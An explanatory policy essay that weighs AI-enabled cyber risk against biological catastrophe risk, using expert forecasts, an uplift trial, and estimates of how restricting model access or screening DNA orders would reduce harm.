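The lower the value a definition implies for a death, the more easily a purely financial disaster qualifies compared with a deadly one. The definition used by Saeri and colleagues therefore makes it easier for cyber disasters to qualify. None of these numbers is wrong, but the surveys' headline percentages aren't directly comparable because they refer to different events.

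In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an event killing 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Fewer expected people to use AI deliberately as a weapon. This is good evidence that a serious cyber disaster is likely to come before a biological one. But an event that kills 50 people is far smaller than a pandemic, so the answers can't show which threat could do more harm at its worst.

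The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and Juelich, October 2026) treats cyber, biological and chemical attacks as credible possibilities. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might lead to the first major attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how that attack may occur. Unlike most claims in this dispute, these predictions can be checked against events. But even a correct prediction of the first attack would not show which threat is greatest, since the easiest attack may come first and the most destructive one later. Because the paper is about terrorism, it also leaves out the fraud and theft that make up most of the cyber estimate.

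### Should biology come first?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns about people who want to commit mass murder but lack the skill. If they have an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it" (quoted in Transformer). He adds that AI may let people who already have the expertise cause even more destruction.

If the yearly risk never goes away, an attack is almost certain eventually, so the important question is how soon. A yearly risk of 1.5 per cent adds up to a 26 per cent chance over 20 years and a 78 per cent chance over a century. At 0.3 per cent a year, the figures are 6 and 26 per cent. The yearly risk would have to be about 3.4 per cent for an attack to be more likely than not within 20 years. The median forecasts are therefore worrying but don't make an attack look inevitable any time soon. They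 could be too low for later years, because the yearly risk may rise as models improve.

A better reason to put biology first is that society may get no chance to learn from smaller disasters. Companies can study a wave of computer break-ins and improve their defences before the next one. The first successful attack with a contagious agent might be catastrophic, so governments have to prepare before there is proof that anyone can carry one out.

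Almost no evidence can refute this argument, because if a trial cuts the estimated probability by a factor of ten, somebody can restore the expected harm by assuming ten times as many deaths. People who use the argument should choose their worst-case assumptions before they see the next trial, and say which results would make them lower their estimate.

### Should cyber come first because it is already happening?

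The first argument for ranking cyber as the greatest risk is that its harm can be measured. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, or 52 per cent more, if it is rapid. These figures cover mostly American losses, and only those that victims chose to report, so the worldwide difference in dollars would be much larger.

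Online fraud was growing before criminals had chatbots, so the doubling since 2022 doesn't show how much AI has contributed, or that limits on frontier models would help much. Many of the experts expected deception to drive the losses, through faked voices and videos, automated victim selection and personalized messages. Older or open models can write convincing emails, so much of this fraud would continue even if criminals couldn't use the best hacking model.

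Someone can therefore accept that cybercrime does more harm each year and still think AI developers should worry more about biology. Banks, police forces and email providers can do much to reduce fraud. An AI company has more influence over risks that depend on its newest models, such as attacks on large companies, to which Anterola and colleagues attribute $18 billion.

The argument from present harm is strongest for spending and staffing whose results can be measured now. Defenders can measure whether a new filter or a faster repair reduces losses, and stop paying for it if it doesn't. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a precaution works against an attack that happens less than once a century.

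### How much should doubts about the biological evidence count?

Some researchers think there is too little evidence to justify the high priority given to biological misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) argues that the focus is justified only if a specific AI model or system could increase the risk. It calls for research on the whole chain of an attack, including materials, skills and laboratories, rather than only on the information a model can provide.

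The studies so far disagree partly because they measure different things. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, from August 2026, contrasts a 2024 RAND experiment with a CNAS report from the same year. RAND found that chatbots did not significantly improve plans for a biological attack, while CNAS warned that AI could speed up terrorists' work by helping them with failed experiments. Both could be right, since a written plan doesn't show what happens when an experiment fails.

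*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects AI to meaningfully increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly because capabilities will spread and planning will get easier. It cautions that the effect could be lower or much higher, particularly for biology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's overall effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and counts propaganda and recruitment among AI's most important uses for terrorists.

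The forecasts for Hong and colleagues' trial give the sceptics some support. The median virologist expected 30 per cent of novices without AI and 40 per cent of those with it to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6 and 5.2 per cent did. The superforecasters came much closer, predicting 8 per cent without AI and 16 per cent with it. People who know laboratory work well may forget how hard it is for a beginner, so there is reason to be careful with expert estimates of what a novice could do.

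After the trial, the 15 forecasters who had predicted its results most accurately lowered their median estimate for a large outbreak from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. That is a third of the 2025 survey's starting figure, but it is still a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Reasonable doubt about AI's contribution therefore weakens the case for putting biology first, but there is still a case for protecting against epidemics.

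### Where would prevention achieve most?

The last measure is how much harm the available defences could avert, because a large risk deserves less money if nothing can reduce it. In the 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large epidemic was 1.25 per cent in that scenario. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

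Those measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 added percentage points, or about 89 per cent. They would prevent 8,500 expected deaths a year if the average epidemic killed a million people, or 850 if it killed 100,000. These are guesses about a hypothetical situation, but they suggest that experts think biological risk is easier to reduce than its worst case might imply. Much of this reduction has yet to be achieved. The American screening policy issued in November 2026 doesn't take full effect until October 2027 and will apply only to buyers with federal funding. Many open models also have weak safeguards.

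For cyber, Anterola and colleagues calculated how far a developer would have to restrict access to a model like Mythos Preview to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5 per cent

Harmful use would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of its level under full public access. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's law, where it applies to a single incident, so it is only a rough yardstick. If cybercrime really costs $100 billion a year, the limit would be about 7 per cent of the public level, and at $1 trillion it would be 0.7 per cent.

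| How people get the model | Added cyber harm in a year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The table gives their central estimates. The rows differ because of assumptions about how well each restriction works, not because of measurements. For example, they assume that vetting leaves the least skilled criminals with 0.1 per cent of the opportunity that public access would give them, and leaves states with 9 per cent. They want outside auditors to check such figures before anyone relies on them.

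If the assumptions are right, vetting could avert more than $67 billion of harm a year, which is more than the biological measures would avert if the average epidemic killed 100,000 people. If it killed a million, the biological measures would avert $85 billion. The cyber benefit may also be brief. An open model with similar abilities could appear within months, and criminals could use it without being vetted, whereas screening DNA orders would still work.

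David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis agreed that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would give "the most bang for our buck". Better disease surveillance and faster vaccines would also save lives in natural epidemics, so money spent on them would do some good even if the sceptics are right about AI.
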